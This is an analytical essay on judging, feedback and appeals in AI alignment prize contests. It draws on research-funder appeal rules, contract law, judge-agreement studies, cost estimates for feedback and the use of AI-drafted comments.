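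#### Judging AI safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide a closer match to alignment prizes in *TASTE*, which tests how well AI models predict which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They estimate that other researchers agree with the reference answers on 77% of the pairs. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the reference answers on 60%, so an organiser could not safely leave appeals to it.

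The 77% figure applies only to relatively clear cases. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four reading each proposal. They compared one researcher's preferences with those of others who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher.

| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All first impressions | 53% |
| After discussion with a partner, where the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
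| The final 92 pairs, which also differed by at least two points on a five-point scale | 77% |

Suppose a student's proposal narrowly loses to another. If the judges' first impressions are no more reliable than those in the top row, a new judge would prefer the student's proposal 47% of the time. Even if the first judge was confident and saw a large gap, a new judge would disagree with the verdict 23% of the time.

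The real figures for a contest may be better. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The ten researchers also sometimes judged proposals outside their specialities.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. Somebody had misread the proposal in 17% of cases and did not know of relevant earlier work in 9%. An appeal could correct these mistakes, which make up about a quarter of the total. But a new judge has no better claim to be right about the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

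A general right to appeal on merit would therefore give a second chance to win by luck, but only to those who appeal. If ten people narrowly miss a prize and each has a 45% chance before a new judge, four or five would succeed on average, and their success wouldn't show that the first panel made an error.

An organiser who has time for more reading would do better to use it before the decision, when it helps every entrant. In the TASTE study, discussion and a record of each judge's confidence identified the more reliable judgments. A second look by the same judge may also help. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), several people rated the same critiques of arguments without seeing one another's ratings. Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123, while Cooper's double-checked ratings differed by 0.077, more than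 a third less. Some of that improvement would be automatic if the average included the revised ratings.

### Appeals at research funders

Large research funders face the same difficulty and generally allow appeals on procedure only. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes its rules in *2.4.2 Appeals of Initial Scientific Review*. An applicant can appeal on four grounds:

- a reviewer was biased
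- a reviewer had a conflict of interest
- the panel lacked the necessary expertise
- a reviewer made a factual error that could have substantially changed the outcome

NIH does not accept an appeal based only on a difference of scientific opinion. The applicant must first discuss the problem with a staff member, and the applicant's institution must support the appeal. If staff don't agree with the appeal, the applicant can take it to an advisory council, which can order a new review or reject the appeal. The council may reject an appeal even when the reviewers clearly made a mistake, if the mistake probably didn't affect the result.

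An applicant who wins an NIH appeal gets another review rather than a grant. Reviewers look at the original application with nothing added, often in a later funding round, and their decision is final. NIH won't review a revised version while the appeal is pending, so an applicant whose application has a fixable weakness may do better to revise it and try again than to appeal.

The European Research Council (ERC) also sends applicants feedback and lets them request a review of how it handled their proposal, but not of the panel's scientific judgment. The European Commission's *Study supporting the evaluation of the EU Executive Agencies* (2026) gives the results.

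| Year | Appeals | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 87 | 3 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 92 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 2023 | 106 | 2 | 1.9% |
| 2024 (incomplete) | 127 | 2 | 1.6% |

Eight of 412 appeals succeeded, or about 2%. Only around 1% of applicants appeal. Some of the researchers and institutions interviewed for the study had noticed inaccurate or unclear comments in evaluation reports, but thought an appeal was too unlikely to succeed to justify the time.

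These figures don't show that the ERC's panels were right 98% of the time. At NeurIPS, a second committee would have accepted about 15% of the papers that the first had turned down. Few of those authors could have won an appeal under the ERC's rules, because the first committee had followed the procedure. The agency also aims to keep appeals below 1.3% of proposals, which is an odd target because discouraging complaints would meet it as well as making fewer mistakes would.

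The ban on merit appeals extends across the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. EIT Manufacturing's *Appeal and redress procedure* (2022) cites the regulation that limits applicants to challenging how an evaluator applied the procedure. Applicants to EU bodies can also go to court. In the EU General Court's *Case T‑328/23* (2026), companies that were refused a supercomputing grant challenged both the rejection and the refusal to review it. Their case raised manifest error, equal treatment and the duty to give reasons. These grounds rest on the duties of public bodies, so an entrant in a private contest usually has to rely on contract law instead.

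### When a contest binds its organiser

An organiser's announcement can be legally binding even if nobody signed it. In the English case of *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company had advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill used it as directed and caught influenza, and the Court of Appeal made the company pay because she had accepted its offer by meeting the conditions. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Robertson v United States* (1952), a tax case about a composer who had won a prize for a symphony, that entering a contest accepts the sponsor's offer and creates an enforceable contract.

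How much the law helps an entrant depends on what the organiser promised. An organiser who guaranteed a $5,000 first prize and then paid nobody would have a weak defence, but if the prize was for the essay that most changed a judge's mind, a court could hardly measure which essay that was.

Contract law also limits changes to the rules. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, someone who offers payment for a completed task generally cannot withdraw the offer once another person has begun the task. Preparing to begin isn't enough, and it is debatable whether drafting an essay without submitting it counts as beginning. Organisers often avoid the question by reserving, as part of the offer, a right to change the rules.

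Courts usually respect a clause that makes the judges' decision final, but the clause doesn't protect every decision. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), which concerned accountants rather than contest judges, the English Court of Appeal upheld an expert's final decision even though one side said it was mistaken. The court would have intervened if the expert had acted fraudulently or had departed from the instructions in an important way. American courts have also tended to uphold contest judges' decisions unless there was fraud, bad faith or a gross mistake. A court is therefore unlikely to intervene because a judge read an essay and underrated it, but is much more likely to do so if the organiser promised that two judges would read each essay and then discarded half of them unread.

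The UK's CAP Code, which covers non-broadcast advertising, requires promoters of competitions with subjective judging to appoint an independent judge, or a panel with at least one independent member. The judges must be competent, and the promoter must give their full names to anyone who asks. Open Philanthropy's secret panel of staff and contractors would have failed both the independence and naming requirements. The code covers promotional marketing, so it may not apply to a foundation's essay contest, particularly one run from California. It is still a useful minimum standard because only one member of a panel has to be independent, and the organiser can choose the others freely.

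### Open Philanthropy's official rules

Open Philanthropy made its decisions "final and binding on all matters pertaining to the Contest". It alone could decide whether an entry was in good faith, who won a tie and whom to disqualify, and it could change the rules at any time by posting a notice. Entrants also released it from nearly all claims arising from their participation.

The rules did contain some definite promises. Judges had to score each criterion from 0 to 10, apply the published weights and choose the entries with the highest totals. Entrants did not see the scores, so they could not check that the judges had done this. If an entrant had known that their essay totalled 7.1 and lost to one with 6.8, they could have shown that Open Philanthropy had broken its rules, and nobody would have had to reread either essay.

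An entrant with a dispute had to take it to a private arbitrator from JAMS, a dispute resolution company, or to a small claims court if the claim qualified. Some of the arbitration terms favoured entrants. They could demand documents, possibly including the scores, as they could in a federal lawsuit. They could take part by telephone, and if they lost, the arbitrator could not make them pay Open Philanthropy's costs. The arbitrator also had to explain the decision in writing.

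The release would have made it hard to win, however, and an entrant could not have been sure that the agreement to arbitrate was even valid. By submitting an entry, each entrant acknowledged that no contract existed with Open Philanthropy, but an agreement to arbitrate is itself a contract. An arbitrator might have read the clause narrowly, to mean that entering didn't create a job or a promise of payment. The drafting was careless elsewhere too, with the rules repeatedly citing the arbitration terms as section 18 when they are in section 19.

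Entrants could reject arbitration and keep their right to sue, but only by sending a letter by certified mail or courier within 60 days of entering. Even those who entered on the last day, 31 May, had only until 30 July, while the judges were not due to finish until about 31 August. Entrants therefore had to decide whether to accept arbitration before they could know if they had a grievance about the judging. Open Philanthropy had promised to keep the rules on its website only until mid-June. Arbitration was optional for residents of the UK and Canada.

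The Future Fund's terms were much shorter. Beckstead ruled out both appeals and liability for damages, but did not name an arbitrator or say which country's law applied. A court might still have heard a claim of fraud, because a promise not to appeal to the organiser doesn't usually prevent that. But an entrant whose only complaint was that Beckstead had misunderstood the essay had no recourse except the superforecasters, who would have had to find the essay themselves.

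Few entrants would sue over an essay. A winner could receive at most $50,000 from Open Philanthropy, and a loser would have to prove both that Open Philanthropy broke a rule and that the essay would otherwise have won.

### Complaining in public

Entrants in alignment prizes usually appeal by writing a forum post or comment. This costs nothing, requires no legal grounds and can work quickly. The Manifund entrant, for example, got an explanation only after complaining on the EA Forum.

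Public pressure can also change rules that a formal appeal cannot. When the European Research Council (ERC) decided to make some unsuccessful applicants wait longer before reapplying, more than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter arguing that the longer waits would discourage bold ideas. *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry*, in Times Higher Education, describes how the council backed down. In *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication*, the council thanked researchers for their suggestions but warned that it might still change the rules to cope with rising numbers of applications. An entrant who thinks one judge misread one essay has fewer allies than researchers who share an objection to a rule.

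Forum complaints favour people who are persistent, write English easily and don't mind annoying an organiser who may later consider them for a grant. Suppose 20 entrants have equally good grounds for complaint but only two post. If the organiser reconsiders only those two essays, the other 18 are worse off than if nobody had complained, because they now face two more competitors.

Authors' confidence is also a poor guide to which papers deserve a second review. Before the 2021 NeurIPS decisions, the typical author put the chance of acceptance at about 70%, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. About a third of the time, authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected thought the rejected one was better. They may sometimes have been right, but co-authors also disagreed about the relative merit of their joint papers about a third of the time.

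The organisers of the cluelessness contest gave disappointed entrants another option by publishing, in *Selected Cluelessness Critique Competition Entries*, most of the essays that had reached the second stage of judging. They told the other entrants that an essay might have been left out for reasons other than its quality, and invited them to post their essays themselves. Readers can then decide whether the judges missed something, though their opinion doesn't change who receives a prize.

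An organiser may be willing to correct a result when the person asking would lose from the correction. One early ELK winner thought a comment by Scott Viteri had about doubled their chance of having the winning idea, and suggested ARC give Viteri a quarter of the prize. The winner believed ARC had done so. Most requests for a correction are less welcome, and an organiser needs a fair way to decide which to accept.

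### A minimal appeal procedure

A small contest can borrow the main parts of NIH's system and leave out most of the paperwork.

1. Before entries open, the organiser publishes the grounds for appeal. Four are enough: the organiser broke a published rule, a judge had an undeclared conflict of interest, somebody added up the scores wrongly, or a judge made a factual mistake about the entry that could have changed the result. Disagreeing with the judges' opinion is not a ground.
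2. With the result, the organiser tells each entrant how far the entry got and gives the main reason it lost. Without this, entrants can't know whether they have grounds.
3. The entrant has 14 days to send one page that identifies the mistake. The entrant cannot revise the entry or add new arguments.
4. The organiser checks the records, asks the judge concerned to look again, and replies within a week. This should settle missing files, wrong totals and obvious misreadings.
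5. If the entrant still disagrees, the appeal goes to a reviewer who was not on the panel and who agreed to the job before the contest began. The reviewer decides only whether the mistake happened and whether it could have affected the result.
6. If the answer to both is yes, the entry returns to the stage where the mistake occurred, and a judge who has not read it before assesses the original version. If it now meets the standard of the winning entries, the organiser pays an additional prize from money it has kept in reserve. Existing winners keep their awards unless they cheated.

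Under this procedure, the student would write that the judges rejected the proposal for not explaining how to calculate the payment, but that the explanation is on page 9. The reviewer can confirm that the calculation is there without knowing much about alignment. A new judge then reads the whole proposal and may decide that the calculation is wrong. The student cannot appeal again, even if they disagree.

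## What these practices cost a small funder

A student can write a one-page appeal in an afternoon, and the organiser may need several hours to deal with it, on top of writing comments for everyone who didn't appeal. A foundation with paid staff can handle that work more easily than two people running a prize alongside their jobs.

### A model of the added work

A rough estimate needs one formula:

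added hours = (entries × feedback time) + (appeals × time per appeal) + time to write public reasons

Feedback time is how long a judge takes to write comments on an entry they have already read. Time per appeal includes the time of everyone who works on the appeal. The formula leaves out the reading and judging that the organiser would do anyway.

The two contests below are illustrations, with one entry per entrant.

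| | Small contest | Large contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 40 | 135 |
| Prize pool | $10,000 | $225,000 |
| Feedback, half an hour per entry | 20 hours | 67.5 hours |
| Appeals from 10% of entrants, three hours each | 12 hours | 40.5 hours |
| Public reasons | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Added time | 42 hours | 118 hours |
| Cost at $75 an hour | $3,150 | $8,850 |
| Share of the prize pool | about 32% | about 4% |

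The cost per entry is similar, at about $79 in the small contest and $66 in the large one. The shares differ so much because the large contest offers about $1,670 in prizes per entry and the small one $250.

Feedback time affects the cost most. If judges take two hours per entry, which is plausible for explaining a flaw in a technical argument, the cost rises to $7,650 for the small contest (77% of its pool) and about $24,000 for the large one (11%). If they take ten minutes, it falls to $2,150 and about $5,500.

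The assumed appeal rate may be too high. Only about 1% of applicants to the European Research Council appeal, and at that rate the large contest would save 36 hours. But those applicants know that their appeals would almost never succeed, and a contest with a friendlier procedure could receive more appeals.

### Time figures from grantmakers

None of the main alignment prizes seems to have published how many hours its judges worked or how long they spent writing comments. The closest figures come from grantmakers, who also have to assess whether an applicant can carry out a plan.

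The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) makes grants for alignment research and other work on humanity's long-run future. Oliver Habryka, then a member of its part-time board, estimated that the board had spent about 80 hours on a round of almost 100 applications, or about 48 minutes each. It's unclear whether he included the time he spent writing long public explanations for many of the 23 grants. Spending half an hour on comments for each of the other 77 applicants would have added 38.5 hours, or almost half, to the total.

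That fits Robert Wiblin's guess, in the comments under *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022), that giving feedback properly might cut an applicant's chance of funding by 30% or 50%, because the funder would get through fewer applications. If the Long-Term Future Fund's board had only 80 hours, it could have handled about a third fewer applications with comments than without. Wiblin would rather have a 20% chance of a grant and no feedback than a 10% chance with it. Contest entrants don't face quite the same choice, since the organiser awards the same prizes however long the judges take. Feedback would mostly make them wait longer.

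The Future Fund rejected more than 1,600 of the 1,700 applications to its open call for grants. Spending half an hour on feedback for each rejection would have taken 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work, at a cost of $60,000. The fund hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, so it could easily have afforded this. Beckstead objected mainly to the demands on his team. He did not want to hire someone just to write feedback, because early hires shape an organisation and the existing staff would have had to check the person's work.

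The Long-Term Future Fund later had the same difficulty with less money. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's departing chair, Bergal (2023), reported 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. Fund managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. Half an hour of feedback for each unfunded applicant would have taken about 308 hours, roughly a year's work for a manager working six hours a week.

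The Long-Term Future Fund cut its public explanations when it ran short of time. In November 2019, Habryka explained in *Long-Term Future Fund* that a set of write-ups was short because the managers had been too busy to provide the usual detail. Bergal later stopped requiring detailed reports because evaluating applications was overwhelming the fund. She thought making more good grants was more valuable than explaining them, but accepted that others might disagree.

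The $75 hourly rate is close to the value of staff time, about $85 an hour, that one commenter calculated from Habryka's estimate of the fund's administrative costs. But a leading alignment researcher's time may be worth far more. At $300 an hour, the small contest's 42 hours would cost $12,600, more than its prize pool.

That is partly why Zhang (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, concluded that detailed feedback is rarely worth a grantmaker's time. He argued that quick comments seldom turn a rejected project into an excellent one, and that applicants may change their plans too much because the advice comes from a funder. Changing a plan well often takes several calls. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) gives an example of what grantmakers could do instead. Moving $1 million to a project ten times as good as the weakest one worth funding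 gains $9 million in value, whereas correcting a decision about a borderline project gains only $500,000.

A prize organiser could similarly spend the time recruiting strong entrants. However, Zhang's argument is about detailed feedback. *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, by the founder of an effective-altruism group in Romania, points out that Zhang's argument cannot justify another fund's practice of sending no feedback by default and one sentence on request.

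Feedback may also be a small part of the cost of running a contest. For a pilot prize of $1 million, Rethink Priorities allowed for operating costs ten times the prize. This was a rough guess based on a conversation with a colleague, and the study's author doubted that the ratio would hold for much larger prizes.

### How the AI Alignment Prize ended

Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the AI Alignment Prize because participation was falling. They wrote that it had stimulated good work but was not worth continuing in its current form.

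In the comments, Vladimir Slepnev said he had suggested stopping and the others had agreed. His main reason was that it was "not fun to work on a project without growth", even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow. Another comment, apparently from someone behind the prize, called it a good way to spend money and said "the main cost is time". A reader asked whether this meant the judges', organisers' or participants' time, but got no answer in the thread.

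One reader thought the organisers had given up too early. With fewer entrants, each has a better chance of winning, so participation should level off. Slepnev replied that nobody would do good safety research just for a chance at $5,000. He thought people entered more for the prestige, and that a contest with fewer entries has less prestige, so participation would keep falling. Participation fell sharply between the second and third rounds, but the last change, from 12 participants to 10 entries, could have been the start of either a levelling off or a further decline.

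Slepnev attributed the early success partly to novelty, and expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Participants had other explanations:

- Newcomers felt they were competing with professional researchers who already had funding.
- The prize increasingly rewarded work that people would have done anyway.
- A year was too short for people to learn that they could count on the prize and plan months of work around it.

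The second complaint was only partly right. One winner said the prize had probably led to an essay being written, or at least to its appearing much sooner. Another developed the winning idea in five to ten hours a week, alongside coursework and unrelated research.

Nobody in the discussion blamed a lack of feedback or unexplained decisions. People who stayed away for those reasons might not have been reading the thread, but the discussion offers little evidence that fuller explanations or a right of appeal would have saved the prize.

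One of the organisers promised to write up the lessons and told readers to pester him if he hadn't done so within a month. The first reminder came about 12 hours before the month was up, from a reader who was also puzzled that the people behind the prize had engaged so little with questions about it. After more reminders, the organiser put a note in his calendar. Someone later looked for the post and asked whether it had come out, but it seems never to have appeared.

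Under the model, the full set of duties would have added 18 hours to the fourth round (5 for feedback, 3 for an appeal and 10 for public reasons). That is $1,350, or about 7% of the $20,000 in prizes. The first round would have been harder because the organisers gave themselves 15 days to judge it, and 42 extra hours would have meant about ten more hours a week for each of them.

Compulsory feedback and appeals would probably have done more to prevent a prize like this one than to improve it. They would have given more work to people who were already losing interest, without addressing any of the reasons entrants gave for staying away. A funder like Open Philanthropy has a much weaker excuse for not offering them, since they would cost it about 4% of the prize pool and it can pay someone to do the work.

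### Disputes, lawyers and reluctant judges

The formula doesn't include the risk of disputes with applicants. Wiblin expected that about one in 100 people who received feedback would get angry and cause trouble. At that rate, if cases are independent, a contest that gives feedback on all of its entries has a 33% chance of at least one dispute with 40 entries and a 74% chance with 135. Beckstead worried that rejected applicants would post badly worded feedback on Twitter or threaten to sue. He thought this would probably happen eventually with thousands of applicants, even if each was unlikely to do it.

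A commenter who had worked with TripleByte, a company that assessed programmers for jobs, replied that such fears were much overblown. TripleByte had given every candidate feedback, however badly they had done, without a lawyer checking the emails. This is one company's experience with job candidates, but Beckstead cited no lawsuits to support the fears.

Legal advice takes up a larger share of a small contest's budget because the fee hardly depends on the number of entries. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and takes five hours to check the rules and the standard wording of rejections, the $2,000 bill is 20% of a $10,000 prize pool but less than 1% of a pool over $200,000.

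Publishing reasons also attracts criticism. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 explanations drew more than 180 comments, many about a $28,000 grant to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to young mathematicians. One reader warned that the harsher comments would make people less willing to become grantmakers, publish their reasons or answer questions about them. Others, including one who disagreed with some of the grants, thought better of the fund because of the detail. Publishing reasons may therefore help a funder earn the trust of donors or entrants.

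The model also assumes that an organiser can always find someone to do the work for $75 an hour. Bergal had trouble recruiting fund managers, especially for technical alignment, because people wanted to concentrate on their own research, and she wasn't convinced they should do otherwise. Alignment prizes need judges from the same small group. If three judges share the small contest's 42 hours, each has 14 extra hours. If one refuses, the other two have 21 hours each, and the panel may have lost the only person who understood a third of the entries.

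### What silence costs

Sending no feedback saves an organiser time but can discourage entrants. Hamp wrote in *Hamp's shortform* that being rejected for a grant without feedback was "extremely demotivating" after almost a year of volunteering. The founder of the Romanian group had met many applicants who felt frustrated and disrespected, and worried most about people who run national groups, because their experience can affect a whole local movement. People with complaints are more likely to speak up, so these accounts don't show how common the reaction is. But they fit the evidence that newcomers who hear nothing are less likely to come back.

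Entrants can also lose time by continuing with a bad idea. In the comments under *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, someone described a rejection from the grantmaker SFF. SFF told the applicant, roughly, that the application was not near the top of the rejected ones, so it would get no detailed feedback. The applicant dropped the project in that form and still thought this was the right decision.

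A comment that takes a judge half an hour to write costs $37.50 in the model. If entrants value their time at $40 an hour, the comment is worth its cost if it saves its reader 56 minutes. If only one reader in 20 learns anything useful, that reader has to save almost 19 hours to cover the cost of all 20 comments, which is still much less than many people spend on an essay. But the funder pays for the comments, and the benefit goes to the entrants.

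A contest could share the cost with entrants by taking it out of the prizes. If the small contest cut its prizes by $3,150, the average entrant's expected winnings would fall by about $79. Someone who wants comments, published reasons and a right of appeal might accept that, but an experienced researcher who expects to win might not. One commenter suggested asking grant applicants how much of their chance of funding they would give up in return for feedback. A prize organiser could put a similar question on the entry form.

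### Cheaper substitutes

The table lists the estimated added hours for quicker ways to inform entrants, with full comments in the first row for comparison. All the times are assumptions, and all except the one for the reading guarantee apply only if somebody has already read the entries.

| Practice | 40 entries | 135 entries | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full comments, half an hour each | 20 hours | 68 hours | – |
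| One digest of common faults | 5 hours | 5 hours | Faults found in only one entry |
| Reason codes: three hours to write them, then two minutes per entry | 4 hours | 8 hours | Detail about the particular fault |
| Full comments for finalists only (10 or 24 people) | 5 hours | 12 hours | Help for everyone else |
| Full comments on request, if a quarter ask | 5 hours | 17 hours | Help for people reluctant to ask |
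| Comments of at most 50 words, ten minutes each | 7 hours | 23 hours | Worked examples and qualifications |
| A guarantee that a judge reads each entry | 0 to 13 hours | 0 to 45 hours | Any explanation |
| AI drafts: three hours to set up, then ten minutes to check each | 10 hours | 26 hours | Some accuracy and personal attention |

A digest is the best value when many entries share a fault, as they did in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. *Future Drought Fund Drought Resilience Innovation Challenges Pilot Program Feedback for applicants* (2026), from Australia's Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry, is a government example that gives all applicants to a grant programme the same general feedback. A digest is least useful to entrants with unusual ideas, who may be the people the funder of an alignment prize most wants to encourage.

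Reason codes can give specific feedback. TripleByte's interviewers ticked boxes for problems such as poor use of a debugging tool, and each ticked box added a prepared paragraph to the email, with advice and links. The commenter estimated that this would take a grantmaker about 30 seconds per applicant once the paragraphs were written. Wiblin, who had opposed detailed feedback, thought choosing the main reason from a list was probably fine.

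A good list of rejection reasons should include some unrelated to quality. When someone asked why the Long-Term Future Fund rejected applications, Habryka's first answer was that a plan had seemed good but he had no time to assess an applicant he didn't know, which he estimated would take five to ten hours. A contest might have a code for "we did not have the expertise to judge this", so that the entrant doesn't assume the idea was bad.

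Giving comments only to finalists limits the work and directs it to people who may be close to winning. According to NFMRI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this Australian medical research funder lacks the resources to advise every applicant, but its chief executive calls shortlisted applicants with feedback and questions before they write a full application. A contest could do the same by asking for a one-page outline first.

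Feedback on request costs less only if few people ask, so the organiser should set a limit in advance, such as the first 20 requests or a random draw. A word limit on feedback keeps well-meaning judges from writing too much, and 50 words are enough to name the weak step in an argument. Limiting the length of entries also helps, because it leaves the judge less to comment on.

A reading guarantee adds no work if the judges already read everything. If they don't, reading 135 long essays would take 45 hours, enough time to write comments on 90 of them. Ferenc Huszár, a critic on the applicants' side of the Future Fund discussion, thought it would help just to know whether anyone had spent more than a minute on an application. An organiser who cannot promise a full reading could promise to spend ten minutes on each entry.

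Publishing statistics costs a funder even less. *David Kristoffersson's quick takes* proposed that AI safety funders do this when they can't give individual feedback. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received about 911 applications and funded 196. One person considering applying had guessed a success rate ten times lower. A contest could publish how many entries reached each stage and tell each entrant where theirs stopped. If the judges ranked the entries, it could also tell each entrant which quarter theirs fell in. SFF did a rougher version of this.

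### Comments drafted by AI

A language model can turn a judge's notes into a clear, polite paragraph in seconds. The best evidence that such help is useful comes from a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). The system checked more than 20,000 peer reviews and sent the reviewers suggestions about vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

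In that trial, people wrote the reviews, AI suggested improvements, and the system withheld any suggestion that failed automated checks. A contest has a weaker safeguard if AI writes the first draft and a busy person is asked to approve it, because that person may skim a fluent paragraph and miss that it criticises a claim that isn't in the entry.

Organisers have good reason not to let AI choose the criticism. Even the best model in *TASTE*, a 2026 study, often disagreed with experienced researchers about which safety proposal was better. *TASTE* did not measure how often AI-written comments contain mistakes, and no alignment prize seems to have published such a figure.

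Mistakes in the AI drafts create work because entrants may appeal. Suppose 10% of the drafts for 135 entries contain a serious error and the person checking them catches four out of five of these errors. About three entrants would still receive a false criticism. If they all appealed, the organiser would spend eight hours on the appeals, a small part of the 42 hours saved by using AI. Without any checking, 13 or 14 entrants would receive a false criticism, and their appeals would take about 40 hours.

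Entrants may also resent automated feedback. Someone involved in running the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that it could convey much warmth, because people value a sign that somebody has given them time. An organiser who refuses to read essays written mostly by AI will find it especially hard to defend rejections written the same way, and should at least disclose the practice.

It is safest for the judge to write the reason in a line or two, have AI expand it, and check the result against the entry. The organiser should keep the original note. If an entrant appeals because the comment misdescribes the entry, the reviewer can then see whether the judge misread it or the AI added the mistake.
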